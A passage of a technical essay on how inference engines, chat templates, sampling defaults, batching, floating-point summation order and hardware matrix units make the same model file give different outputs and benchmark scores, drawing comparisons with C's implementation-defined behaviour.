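Developers mostly distribute language models in one of two formats, safetensors or GGUF. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a file with a header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. The numbers are little-endian, and each matrix is stored row by row. The header can hold free-form notes, but the format has no fields for the tokenizer, the chat template or the calculation that uses the weights. The library doesn't check the values, so a file may contain infinities or NaNs.

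GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, covers more. According to its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file should contain everything a program needs to load the model. It can hold the vocabulary, the IDs of special tokens and a chat template. But the specification warns that an engine's tokenizer working from this vocabulary "may have lower accuracy than the original tokenizer", and its section on prompt formats contains only a note that it still needs to be written. The file also omits the sequence of operations needed to run the model, so each engine's developers must implement each type of model themselves.

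Many GGUF entries are optional. Under the specification, a program that reads a file with a missing entry should treat the value as unknown and "either default or error as appropriate". One engine may therefore refuse a file that another loads with a default value, even though both follow the specification.

Byte order causes the same problem in GGUF files as it does in C. The files are little-endian by default but may be big-endian, and the specification provides no marker to tell them apart. *ggml*, a change Teo made to llama.cpp in June 2025, added a check that infers the byte order from the format version, which is stored near the start of the file and is 3 in current files. A program that reads those four bytes in the wrong order gets 3 × 256³, or 50,331,648. llama.cpp now rejects a version number whose lowest 16 bits are all zero, with an error message suggesting a possible byte-order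 mismatch. The check works like a `static_assert` in C, and it relies on knowing the correct version number in advance. Most rows in the table have no such known value.

Neither format determines the precision of the calculation. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the transformers engine expands a quantized GGUF file to FP32 on loading, and a comment in the example code mentions two 16-bit formats as alternatives. llama.cpp keeps the weights compressed, so the two engines do different arithmetic on the same file.

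### ONNX, which also describes the calculation

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) comes closer to a language standard. Its files contain a graph of operations as well as the weights, and developers use it more for image models and small devices than for serving large language models. The ONNX specification defines the graph, the data types and a versioned set of operators. Once an operator is considered stable, later versions must not change its meaning. The schema text reproduced in Unity's *Class TensorProto* requires raw numbers to be stored in little-endian byte order and IEEE 754 formats.

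The ONNX specification states that a model without random operations, given the same input, "is expected to produce the same output". It doesn't prescribe how a program should execute the graph, and it lets the program replace a function's definition with its own optimised kernel. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that ONNX doesn't fix the order of floating-point operations, and without that order nobody can verify exactly what a network will compute. The paper also notes that the documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image models, in a single sentence, and refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of several other operators. It adds that PyTorch and Keras let users fix which algorithm carries out an operation, while ONNX Runtime, the main program for running ONNX files, does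 not.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) gives a more favourable assessment, describing ONNX as having a mathematical semantics. The two assessments are compatible, since a formula for a sum defines its value for real numbers but not the order in which a computer adds and rounds. A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter version for safety-related systems. Jenn presented the group's first results in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, and discussed where ONNX falls short for certification. If the group succeeds, aircraft makers will have something like the C standard for small networks, though chatbot operators have no comparable project.

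### From a conversation to tokens

A model learns its chat template during training. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* shows the same short greeting and reply in two models' templates. Gemma 4's template puts one marker before each turn and another after it, and labels the replies "model". LFM2's template uses different markers, adds one at the start of the text, and labels the replies "assistant". Templates get more complicated when they also cover reasoning, tools and images.

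If an engine applies the wrong template, it has no equivalent of a C syntax error to report, because the model accepts any sequence of token numbers from its vocabulary and returns logits for the next token. The user sees a fluent reply that may be somewhat worse.

The beginning-of-sequence token is easy to get wrong. Some developers put this marker at the start of every text during training, so the input to their models should also contain it once. The chat template, the tokenizer or the engine can add it, and if two of them do, the input contains it twice.

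### Sampling defaults

After the model produces its logits, the engine picks a token according to its settings. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has documented defaults of 0.8 for temperature and 1.1 for repetition penalty. Docker's *Configuration options* lists the same two values for llama.cpp, along with three filters that keep only the 40 highest-scoring tokens, keep only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, and drop those below a minimum probability.

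An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 makes the three filters irrelevant, because the highest-scoring token always passes them. The repetition penalty still matters. It changes the logit z of every token that has appeared recently, in Ollama's case within the last 64 tokens. With a penalty r, the usual rule is

z′ = z / r if z is positive, and z′ = z × r if z is negative.

Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 20 and 19, and only the first has appeared recently. A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the first token's logit to 18.2, so greedy decoding picks the second. This helps when a model would otherwise repeat one sentence forever. But in a calculation, where each step has to repeat numbers from the previous one, the penalty can push the model towards a wrong number.

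### Five engines compared with a reference

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured how changing the inference engine affects benchmark scores. It compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama against a reference, Hugging Face transformers. Each engine ran five models with 4 to 30 billion weights on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (advanced science), SimpleQA Verified (facts) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

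The researchers tried to keep everything else the same. All runs used one NVIDIA H100 chip, one software container, FP16 weights and greedy decoding. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that no engine would use its own, and sent one request at a time. Ordinary models could generate up to 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, up to 32,768. They repeated every configuration with twelve random seeds.

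For each model and benchmark, the table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six programs.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

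The 16.60-point gap between transformers, at 78.47%, and Ollama, at 61.87%, amounts to about 219 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions. It is the largest gap in the table, where the median is about 3.3 points. Both gaps above ten points come from Ollama's scores. Without Ollama, the DeepSeek model's gap on GSM8K falls to 4.93 points and Llama's to less than one.

Most configurations gave the same score with every seed, so chance variation between runs can't explain most of the gaps between engines. The gaps may still be weak evidence of which engine is better. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 3.54-point gap amounts to seven answers. When the model is nearly undecided on some questions, an engine that rounds differently can gain or lose that many answers, and do so identically on every run. The rankings are consistent with this, since Transformers had the best average rank but was the sole leader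 in only 7 of the 20 combinations, and a statistical test did not show it to be better than any other engine.

Models far apart in ability ranked in the same order on every engine. The only reversal was on GPQA. Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 35.86% to 33.33% under transformers, but trailed it by 35.35% to 35.86% under LMDeploy, a difference of one question.

Pape and colleagues then looked for causes by changing one setting at a time. Two defaults had the largest effects. Ollama added a beginning-of-sequence token to prompts whose templates already contained one, even in a mode meant to pass the prompt through unchanged, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied its repetition penalty of 1.1. The GSM8K scores before and after each correction were:

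| Correction | Model and engine | Before | After | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra token | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 74.30% | 82.64% | 84.23% |
| Remove the extra token | DeepSeek, Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 78.47% |
| Remove the extra token | DeepSeek, LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | 78.47% |
| Set the penalty to 1.0 (off) | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 74.30% | 75.97% | 84.23% |
| Set the penalty to 1.0 (off) | DeepSeek, Ollama | 61.87% | 73.54% | 78.47% |

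For LMDeploy, removing one token closes all but three questions of the gap. Neither default reduced Qwen3 4B's accuracy, because its template has no beginning-of-sequence token and switching off the penalty made no difference. A team that had tested Ollama only with this model would have concluded that Ollama's defaults were harmless. The corrections raised accuracy less on GPQA, by between 0 and 4.55 points.

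The researchers tested the two Ollama corrections separately, each time starting from the original settings, and reported no run with both. Adding the two gains would bring Ollama to 84.31% for Llama, almost exactly the reference score, but to 80.89% for the DeepSeek model, 2.4 points above the reference. The corrections probably overlap, with either one enough to fix some of the same questions, but only a run with both could show how much of the 16.6 points remains. Even when their defaults agree, the engines differ numerically, in ways that raised some scores and lowered others.

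llama.cpp's result is a warning about documentation. Docker lists a penalty of 1.1 for it, yet the DeepSeek model scored 78.24% on llama.cpp, far from Ollama's 61.87%. The penalty was probably off in that setup. The researchers ran llama.cpp through a Python package, which can set defaults of its own, and defaults also change between versions. The safest entry in an inventory is the value that the running program reports, with the manual as a second-best source.

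### Length limits

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with vLLM and greedy decoding, changing only the maximum reply length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

The model's mathematical ability did not change between runs. With a limit of 8 tokens, the engine cut off every reply before it reached a result. At 256 tokens it still cut off 59.2% of replies, and accuracy was 51.55%. At 512 the share fell to 3.0% and accuracy rose to 92.04%. Raising the limit to 1,024 added only 1.14 points and left 0.2% of replies cut off. The share of replies that hit the limit is therefore worth checking before trusting a low score.

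An operator who switches on a model's reasoning mode without raising the token limit can make a good model appear to fail. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning and never began its answer. It still scored 8.4% accuracy, presumably because the scoring program sometimes found the right number in the unfinished reasoning.

The program that extracts the answer from a reply isn't part of the inference stack, but it belongs on an evaluator's list for the same reason. When Verma scored one fixed set of replies with three extraction rules, accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. In a safety evaluation, a short limit on reply length could also mislead the judge. If the engine stops a reply after an opening warning, the reply looks like a refusal even if it would have gone on to give dangerous instructions.

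The software also limits the length of the prompt. Ollama's documentation gives a default context window of 2,048 tokens, so a conversation of 3,000 tokens doesn't fit. An engine can reject such a prompt, which is easy to notice, or drop part of it. If it drops the beginning, where the operator's safety instructions usually are, the model may answer without them.

### Kernels, parallelism, caching and hardware

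The layers below the engine's settings mostly change how the computer rounds and adds, which shifts logits slightly. An inventory can record these choices without predicting their effect. It would list the versions of the engine and its libraries, the attention kernel, the chip model, the number of chips and how the engine divides work among them, and whether prefix caching is on.

Some of these choices are easy to miss because one engine offers several options. Verma changed only the attention kernels within a single engine, and the generated text differed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Different text often leads to the same final answer, so this figure is an upper bound on the share of prompts where a benchmark result would change.

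Pape and colleagues found another such choice in the rule "always choose the highest-scoring token", which doesn't specify what to do when two tokens have exactly the same logit. PyTorch takes the token with the lower ID. LMDeploy's kernel compares many tokens in parallel, so which one it takes depends on timing.

In these tests, changing the chip had less effect than changing the engine. When Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model repeated GSM8K on NVIDIA L40 chips, no engine's score moved by a full point for either model, while the gaps between engines stayed at 11.45 and 17.21 points. Both chips come from one maker and run the same software, so the result is weak evidence for how scores would change on AMD's or Google's hardware.

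### Routing and product settings

Who runs the engine determines how much of this list anyone can fill in. In January 2026, Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines. Of these, 121 were programs that users install themselves, all but one of them with public source code. Another 51 were hosted platforms, all proprietary, and the other 28 were routers, services that pass each request to one of several providers.

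A hosted platform can change its engine, hardware or copy of the model without telling its customers. A router can also translate settings from one provider's format to another's, or retry a failed request elsewhere, so two consecutive prompts may run on different companies' stacks. For these services, many rows of the inventory can't be filled in, and marking them as unknown is more accurate than assuming the engine's usual default.

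Companies make further choices in the software above the engine. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced weeks of user complaints about worse answers from Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three changes in its products. It said the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model, was unaffected.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn, so the model kept working while losing the record of why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction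 to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Later tests of individual prompt lines showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The changes reached different users at different times, which made them look like one vague decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the length instruction. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug, one by suppressing it in most sessions.

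The incident concerned programming, but safety results can be affected in the same way. An outside evaluator who tested these models through the API that spring, with their own settings, would have measured behaviour that Claude Code's users were not getting. The inventory therefore has to include the system prompt, the default effort and the rules for trimming a conversation. Of the three changes, a reader of documentation could have found the effort setting, which Anthropic announced in the program, but no documentation would have listed the bug.

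### How far the comparison with C holds

One model file, like one C source file, can give several results even when no program is at fault or raises an error. The C standard counts control options as part of an implementation, so by its definition Ollama with a repetition penalty of 1.1 and Ollama with a penalty of 1.0 would be two implementations.

The comparison with C weakens because no standard defines a model's correct output. C leaves the order of evaluation in `next(), next()` open, but a compiler that makes the program print "1 1" has a bug. No similar rule limits what an engine may return for a prompt. Pape and colleagues reasonably chose transformers as their reference, but the DeepSeek model scored 20.57% on LiveCodeBench with transformers and 25.14% with vLLM, and these scores don't show which implementation is correct. The closest substitute for a standard is the stack the model's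 developer tested it on, if the developer has described that stack.

C leaves the accuracy of even basic floating-point operations to each implementation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that tools that try to prove properties of neural networks written in C must therefore approximate or allow for several results.

Another difference is that an engine's developers need not document their choices. Ollama's manual gives the repetition penalty, so a careful reader could have predicted its effect on a calculation. Pape and colleagues had to trace the extra beginning-of-sequence token by experiment. In C's terms, most rows of the inventory are unspecified behaviour that developers may have documented. The doubled token is closer to undefined behaviour, because the model's developers trained it on texts with one such token and promise nothing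 about texts with two.

A C compiler's implementation-defined choices stay fixed for a given version and set of options, but some of an inference stack's choices change from one request to the next, depending on the cache's contents, the other requests arriving at that moment or the provider a router selects. An inventory should mark these choices separately, because they are harder to test. A tester can record a template or a penalty once per deployment, but has to send the same prompt many times to see the effects of a choice that varies.

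## How precision and the order of arithmetic change a model's output

Two inference stacks can use the same template, tokens and settings and still compute different logits, usually because they add the same numbers in a different order. In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that the two results can differ, because the computer rounds after each addition.

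### One sum in three formats

BF16, a common format for running language models, stores 7 fraction bits, so neighbouring BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻⁷, or 0.0078125, apart. The computer has to round any result that falls between them. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 as an example.

If a program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1.0 makes 1.0043. The nearest BF16 numbers are 1.0 and 1.0078125, and their midpoint is 1.00390625. Since 1.0043 is above the midpoint, the program rounds it up to 1.0078125.

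Now suppose the program starts with 0.0016 + 1.0. The result, 1.0016, is below the midpoint, so it rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0. The two small numbers change the total only if they are added together first, because neither is large enough to change it alone.

| Format | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbours just above 1 | Small numbers first | 1.0 and 0.0016 first |
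|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078125 | 1.0078125 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0009766 | 1.0039063 | 1.0048828 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.0000001 | 1.0043000 | 1.0043000 |

In FP16 the order still matters, but the two results differ by only an eighth as much. In FP32 this sum is the same in either order, but adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders changes the last bits.

Many kernels reduce the problem by keeping the running total in FP32 and rounding to 16 bits only when they write out the result. That last rounding can still magnify a tiny difference. Suppose adding the same numbers in two different orders gives totals of 1.0039061 and 1.0039064. These fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 values, so the first rounds to 1.0 and the second to 1.0078125. Few totals are that close to a midpoint, so most outputs agree exactly and a few differ by a whole BF16 step.

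### From a rounding difference to a different answer

The model's next layer multiplies that output by its weights, adds thousands of other products and rounds again. Some differences disappear in the rounding, while others spread to many numbers. Pape and colleagues compared engines at every layer boundary and found no single layer that caused the divergence. Small differences built up from layer to layer until they reached the logits.

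Under greedy decoding, a small change in token probabilities changes the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question on two configurations in BF16, and the answers first differed at a choice between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model picked "have".

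A single rounding step is enough to explain this. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A lead of 0.125 in the logits makes a token exp(0.125), or 1.133, times as probable, which matches the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91. In the other run the lead had vanished. The probabilities of the next three tokens also fit the logit for "know" dropping by one step while the others stayed the same. This explanation is reconstructed from the published probabilities, but BF16 is coarse enough at this size for one rounding to erase a lead of almost six percentage points.

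Once a token has flipped, the two answers rarely come back together. The chance of at least one flip grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a probability p of flipping, independently of the others, the probability that an answer of n tokens diverges somewhere is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance of a flip at each token, is 1 in 10,000 (an illustrative value), an answer of 500 tokens diverges about 5% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. At 32,768 tokens, a common limit for reasoning models, this rises to 96%. Real flips aren't spread this evenly, since they depend on how often the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models, so these models have more chances to diverge, and their answers are also longer.

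### Why the same prompt can give different answers on one server

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows that parallel work inside a graphics processor is mostly the wrong explanation for why a language model's answers vary at temperature 0. Many engineers attribute the variation to thousands of calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, with the chip adding up the results as they arrive. But when a short program in the article multiplies the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor, every result has the same bits.

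Some kernels add numbers in order of arrival, using an instruction called an atomic add, with which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The kernels a language model normally needs to produce an answer don't do this. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores compute partial sums that the kernel combines in a fixed order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore return exactly the same answers.

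A user controls only one of those requests. The engine batches it with whatever else has arrived, and a kernel's reduction order depends partly on the batch size. He's post demonstrates this by running a matrix multiplication on one row alone and then on the same row in a batch of 2,048. Mathematically, the other rows have no influence on that row's results, yet the results differed by up to 1,669. The difference is this large because the test used large numbers, with single products of up to a million.

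Such a kernel is not batch-invariant, which means that a request's result can depend on how many other requests the engine processes with it. Three operations in a typical language model add up long lists of numbers, and each can lose batch invariance in a different way.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers for each token so that their typical size stays constant:

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n).

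With many tokens in a batch, the kernel gives each core one token, and that core adds up all n squares. With few tokens, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each token's squares among several cores and then adds their partial sums. It might add 4,096 squares as four sums of 1,024 squares each, which changes the rounding.

In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into square tiles and gives each core a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers with tiles of 128 by 128 makes only 64 tiles, while an H100 has 132 cores. The kernel can split the long sums behind each tile to use the idle cores, as in normalisation. For small batches, it may also switch to a matrix instruction that does its arithmetic in a different order. For a single token, the fastest kernels usually don't use the chip's matrix units.

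Attention is harder to keep consistent, because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and the engine may process those in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the engine has 80 tokens in its cache and 48 new ones. A kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks. Adding five partial sums can round differently from adding four, so the model's output may depend on what the engine had cached.

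When the model generates one token at a time, attention kernels also split these sums to keep the cores busy. Dividing 1,000 tokens evenly among four cores gives pieces of 250, but with more requests in the batch, the kernel might use two pieces of 500. Thinking Machines Lab's solution fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. If the size is set to 256, then 1,000 tokens always make three full pieces and one of 232, regardless of how many requests are in the batch.

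To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At token 103, after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits produced the other versions. With batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, all 1,000 texts were identical.

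Verma tested Qwen3-8B with one prompt in batches of several sizes. In the original test, a batch of 8 changed the text at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 did not. When Verma repeated the test five times, the change at token 58 did not recur and the model produced only one text. The number of distinct texts would be different for another prompt. The model gpt-oss-20b produced three or four distinct texts per test.

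The difference may come from gpt-oss-20b's mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer sends a token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert and change far more than the last bit. Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model. However, Verma did not record which experts the models used, and the models also differ in size and training.

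To a user, the effect of batch size is what the C standard calls unspecified behaviour, since several results are possible and nothing in the reply indicates which one occurred. Someone who runs the server can bring it closer to implementation-defined behaviour by fixing the batch size or using batch-invariant kernels.

### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with vLLM and greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They tested each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

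The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two benchmarks of mathematical problems.

| Benchmark and format | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, BF16 | 9.15 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, FP16 | 5.74 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
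| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model is a standard deviation across 12 configurations, so the gap between the best and worst was wider, at least 17.5 points. But AIME'24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.33 points, so the whole effect could come from the model answering six questions differently on its best and worst configurations. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

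The text changed much more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of this model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations, often early, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Most of the diverging answers must still have reached the same result, or the scores would have changed much more.

The two DeepSeek reasoning models varied more than the ordinary models on AIME'24. Their answers also varied more in length, with a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens for a typical AIME'24 question in BF16, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5 and 120 for Llama. Anyone comparing how long two models think before answering should therefore check that both ran on the same configuration.

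FP32 removed nearly all the variation but took roughly twice the memory and running time of BF16. FP16 reduced it in most cases, but the Llama-based DeepSeek model varied more in FP16 than in BF16 on AIME'24.

The researchers also measured how each part of the configuration separately affected the variation in the leading token's probability. The variation was larger with four chips than with two, which is plausible because more chips mean more partial sums to add. It was also larger with small batches, and slightly larger on the A100 than on the L40S. The researchers offer explanations for the last two results but didn't test them.

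Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. When they averaged 64 runs per question, the standard deviation on AIME'24 across six combinations of chip count and batch size stayed below 0.9 points for every model and format, and FP32 was no longer consistently better than BF16. A rounding difference probably acts much like a new random seed, so averaging smooths it out along with the rest of the randomness. For an evaluator who can't use FP32, averaging many sampled runs gives a steadier score than one greedy run, although it doesn't make any single answer repeatable.

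### Attention kernels, prefix caching and exact ties

Operators can choose the attention kernel, whereas batch size and hardware are partly outside their control. Verma switched vLLM from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, two libraries that compute the same attention formula. The switch changed the text of Qwen3-8B's replies to 52% of 256 GSM8K prompts. With a higher length limit, which let nearly all replies finish, the figure was 55%. It was 43% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Llama 3.1 8B.

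As a control, Verma reran the prompts on Qwen3-8B with the same attention library, and fewer than 1% of the texts changed. Switching the library therefore caused almost all of the difference in these figures. Accuracy with the higher limit was 90.2% under FlashAttention and 92.6% under FlashInfer. This gap of about six questions in a single comparison is too small to conclude that one library makes the model better at mathematics.

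Prefix caching is another setting that saves work without changing the formula. The engine stores intermediate results for the start of a prompt, such as a system prompt that every conversation shares, and calculates only the rest. This changes how the engine splits the sums in attention and how many tokens each kernel handles at once. Verma compared runs with and without prefix caching on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions.

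| Model | Texts changed | Change in accuracy, points | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.10 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | +0.90 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.00 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The last column follows from the other results. For Qwen3.5-9B, average accuracy did not change, but about one question in 45 got a different verdict. Such changes can cancel out in an average score. They matter more in a safety evaluation, where a few harmful answers may count for more than the average.

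Pape and colleagues switched off prefix caching in four engines. On GSM8K this changed accuracy by between −1.06 and +0.46 points. On GPQA Diamond most changes were about one point or less, but the DeepSeek model gained 3.54 points under Ollama, or seven of the 198 questions. In vLLM and SGLang they also switched off CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of kernel launches that the engine replays to save time. The largest effect was about 1.5 points, on GPQA. Several scores did not change, but even then some individual answers did.

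FP16 numbers between 16 and 32 are about 0.016 apart, so two leading tokens can easily receive exactly the same logit. LMDeploy's choice in such a tie depends on timing. Pape and colleagues changed it to take the lower token ID, as PyTorch does. After this change, five of the six scores across three models and two benchmarks moved by half a point or less, but the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA fell from 35.86% to 32.32%.

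Correcting the tie-breaking rule, which no benchmark report would mention, also removes the only change in ranking in the engine comparison. Under LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model had led Qwen3 4B by one question, but with the corrected rule it scores 32.32% to Qwen3 4B's 34.85%.

Inference stacks also differ in the precision they use inside their kernels. llama.cpp and Ollama add up the products of a matrix multiplication in FP32 even when the weights are in FP16. Pape and colleagues describe this as a source of rounding differences but didn't measure its effect separately. More precise addition should bring the logits closer to their exact values, but it won't necessarily raise the benchmark score, because rounding can also tip a near-tie towards the right answer. None of the numerical optimisations Pape and colleagues tested consistently raised or lowered scores.

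### How matrix units add

*A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) notes that a library's kernels, the parts of a chip and the communication between chips can each impose their own order of addition. An engineer can read the source code of an open kernel, but at the lowest level the order is set in hardware. Modern accelerators contain matrix units, such as NVIDIA's Tensor Cores and AMD's Matrix Cores, that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. According to *FTTN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the makers don't publicly document how many extra bits these units keep, in what order they add or how they treat very small numbers.

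Researchers have therefore worked out the behaviour from the systems' outputs. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, describe a tool called FPRev that finds the order in which a system adds numbers. It gives the system a list of ones to add, with one entry replaced by a huge number M and another by −M. Adding 1 to M leaves M unchanged after rounding, so every 1 added to M or −M before the two cancel is lost. The result is the number of ones that the system added after M and −M had cancelled.

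The result of adding M, 1, −M and 1 depends on the order of addition when M is so large that M + 1 rounds to M. Adding from left to right loses the first 1, cancels M against −M and then adds the last 1, which gives 1. Adding in pairs gives M + 1 = M and −M + 1 = −M, which sum to 0. FPRev reconstructs the whole order of addition by moving M and −M to different positions in the list.

Xie and colleagues found that PyTorch's plain sum used the same order on three generations of NVIDIA chips, the V100, A100 and H100, but its matrix multiplication did not. In each step of a half-precision multiplication, the Tensor Cores add together the running total and four products on the V100, eight on the A100 and sixteen on the H100. They line up all the terms with the largest one, cut off the digits that no longer fit and add what is left.

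The number of values a unit adds at once can change the result. For example, a unit that keeps three significant digits might add 0.006, 0.006, 0.006 and 1.00. If it adds all four at once, it aligns them with 1.00, keeps two decimal places and cuts each 0.006 to 0.00, so the result is 1.00. If it takes two at a time, it first gets 0.012. It then aligns this total with the remaining 0.006 and 1.00, which cuts the three numbers to 0.01, 0.00 and 1.00, so the result is 1.01. The exact sum is 1.018. Real units keep at least 24 bits, so the errors are far smaller but arise in the same way.

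A chip's numerical features seem to depend more on its generation than on its price. In *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) found that the RTX 3060, a consumer card, has the same numerical features as the A100, a data-centre chip with the same architecture.

Hardware can also differ in how it handles very small numbers. The smallest FP16 number with full precision is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. Below that, the format can still represent numbers, called subnormal numbers, but with fewer and fewer digits. Some hardware replaces them with zero, which engineers call flushing. AMD's MI200 chips, for example, do this in 16-bit matrix instructions. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes a test for flushing that multiplies a subnormal number by 1 and checks whether the result is zero.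 BF16 has as wide a range as FP32, so ordinary values in a model are rarely small enough for flushing to matter.

Tests of this kind find only what somebody thought to test. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) therefore adds random inputs, compares the real chip's results with those of a software model, and treats each disagreement as a sign that the model lacks a feature. This method is called differential testing, and McKeeman used it to test compilers.

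Fixing the order of addition isn't enough to make different hardware give the same result. *CertiSum* (2026) separates results that repeat from run to run, results that stay the same however an operator divides the work among chips, and results that are the same on all hardware. A fixed order can achieve the first two but doesn't guarantee the third, because two hardware makers may each fix a different order. Getting the same result on all hardware requires a stronger method, such as rounding only at the end, because the correctly rounded sum doesn't depend on the order. Results can also differ between C++ implementations, because the standard specifies so little about floating point. *Reproducible floating-point results* (2025), a proposal to the C++ committee, would address this by adding functions that guarantee equal results on all implementations.

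### Integer arithmetic and the rounding right shift

Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so its order doesn't matter. Many engines use integers to save memory and time. In 8-bit quantization, the engine stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127 and converts the incoming numbers the same way. It multiplies these integers together, adds the products into a 32-bit total, then multiplies the total by a scale to return it to its proper size.

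On small devices without fast floating-point hardware, the scale itself can consist of integers. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, mentions one such method, HAWQ-V3, which uses scales of the form b/2ᶜ. A program can then multiply by b and shift right by c places. To round to the nearest integer rather than always down, it first adds half of 2ᶜ:

```c
int32_t y = (acc * b + (1 << (c - 1))) >> c;
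```

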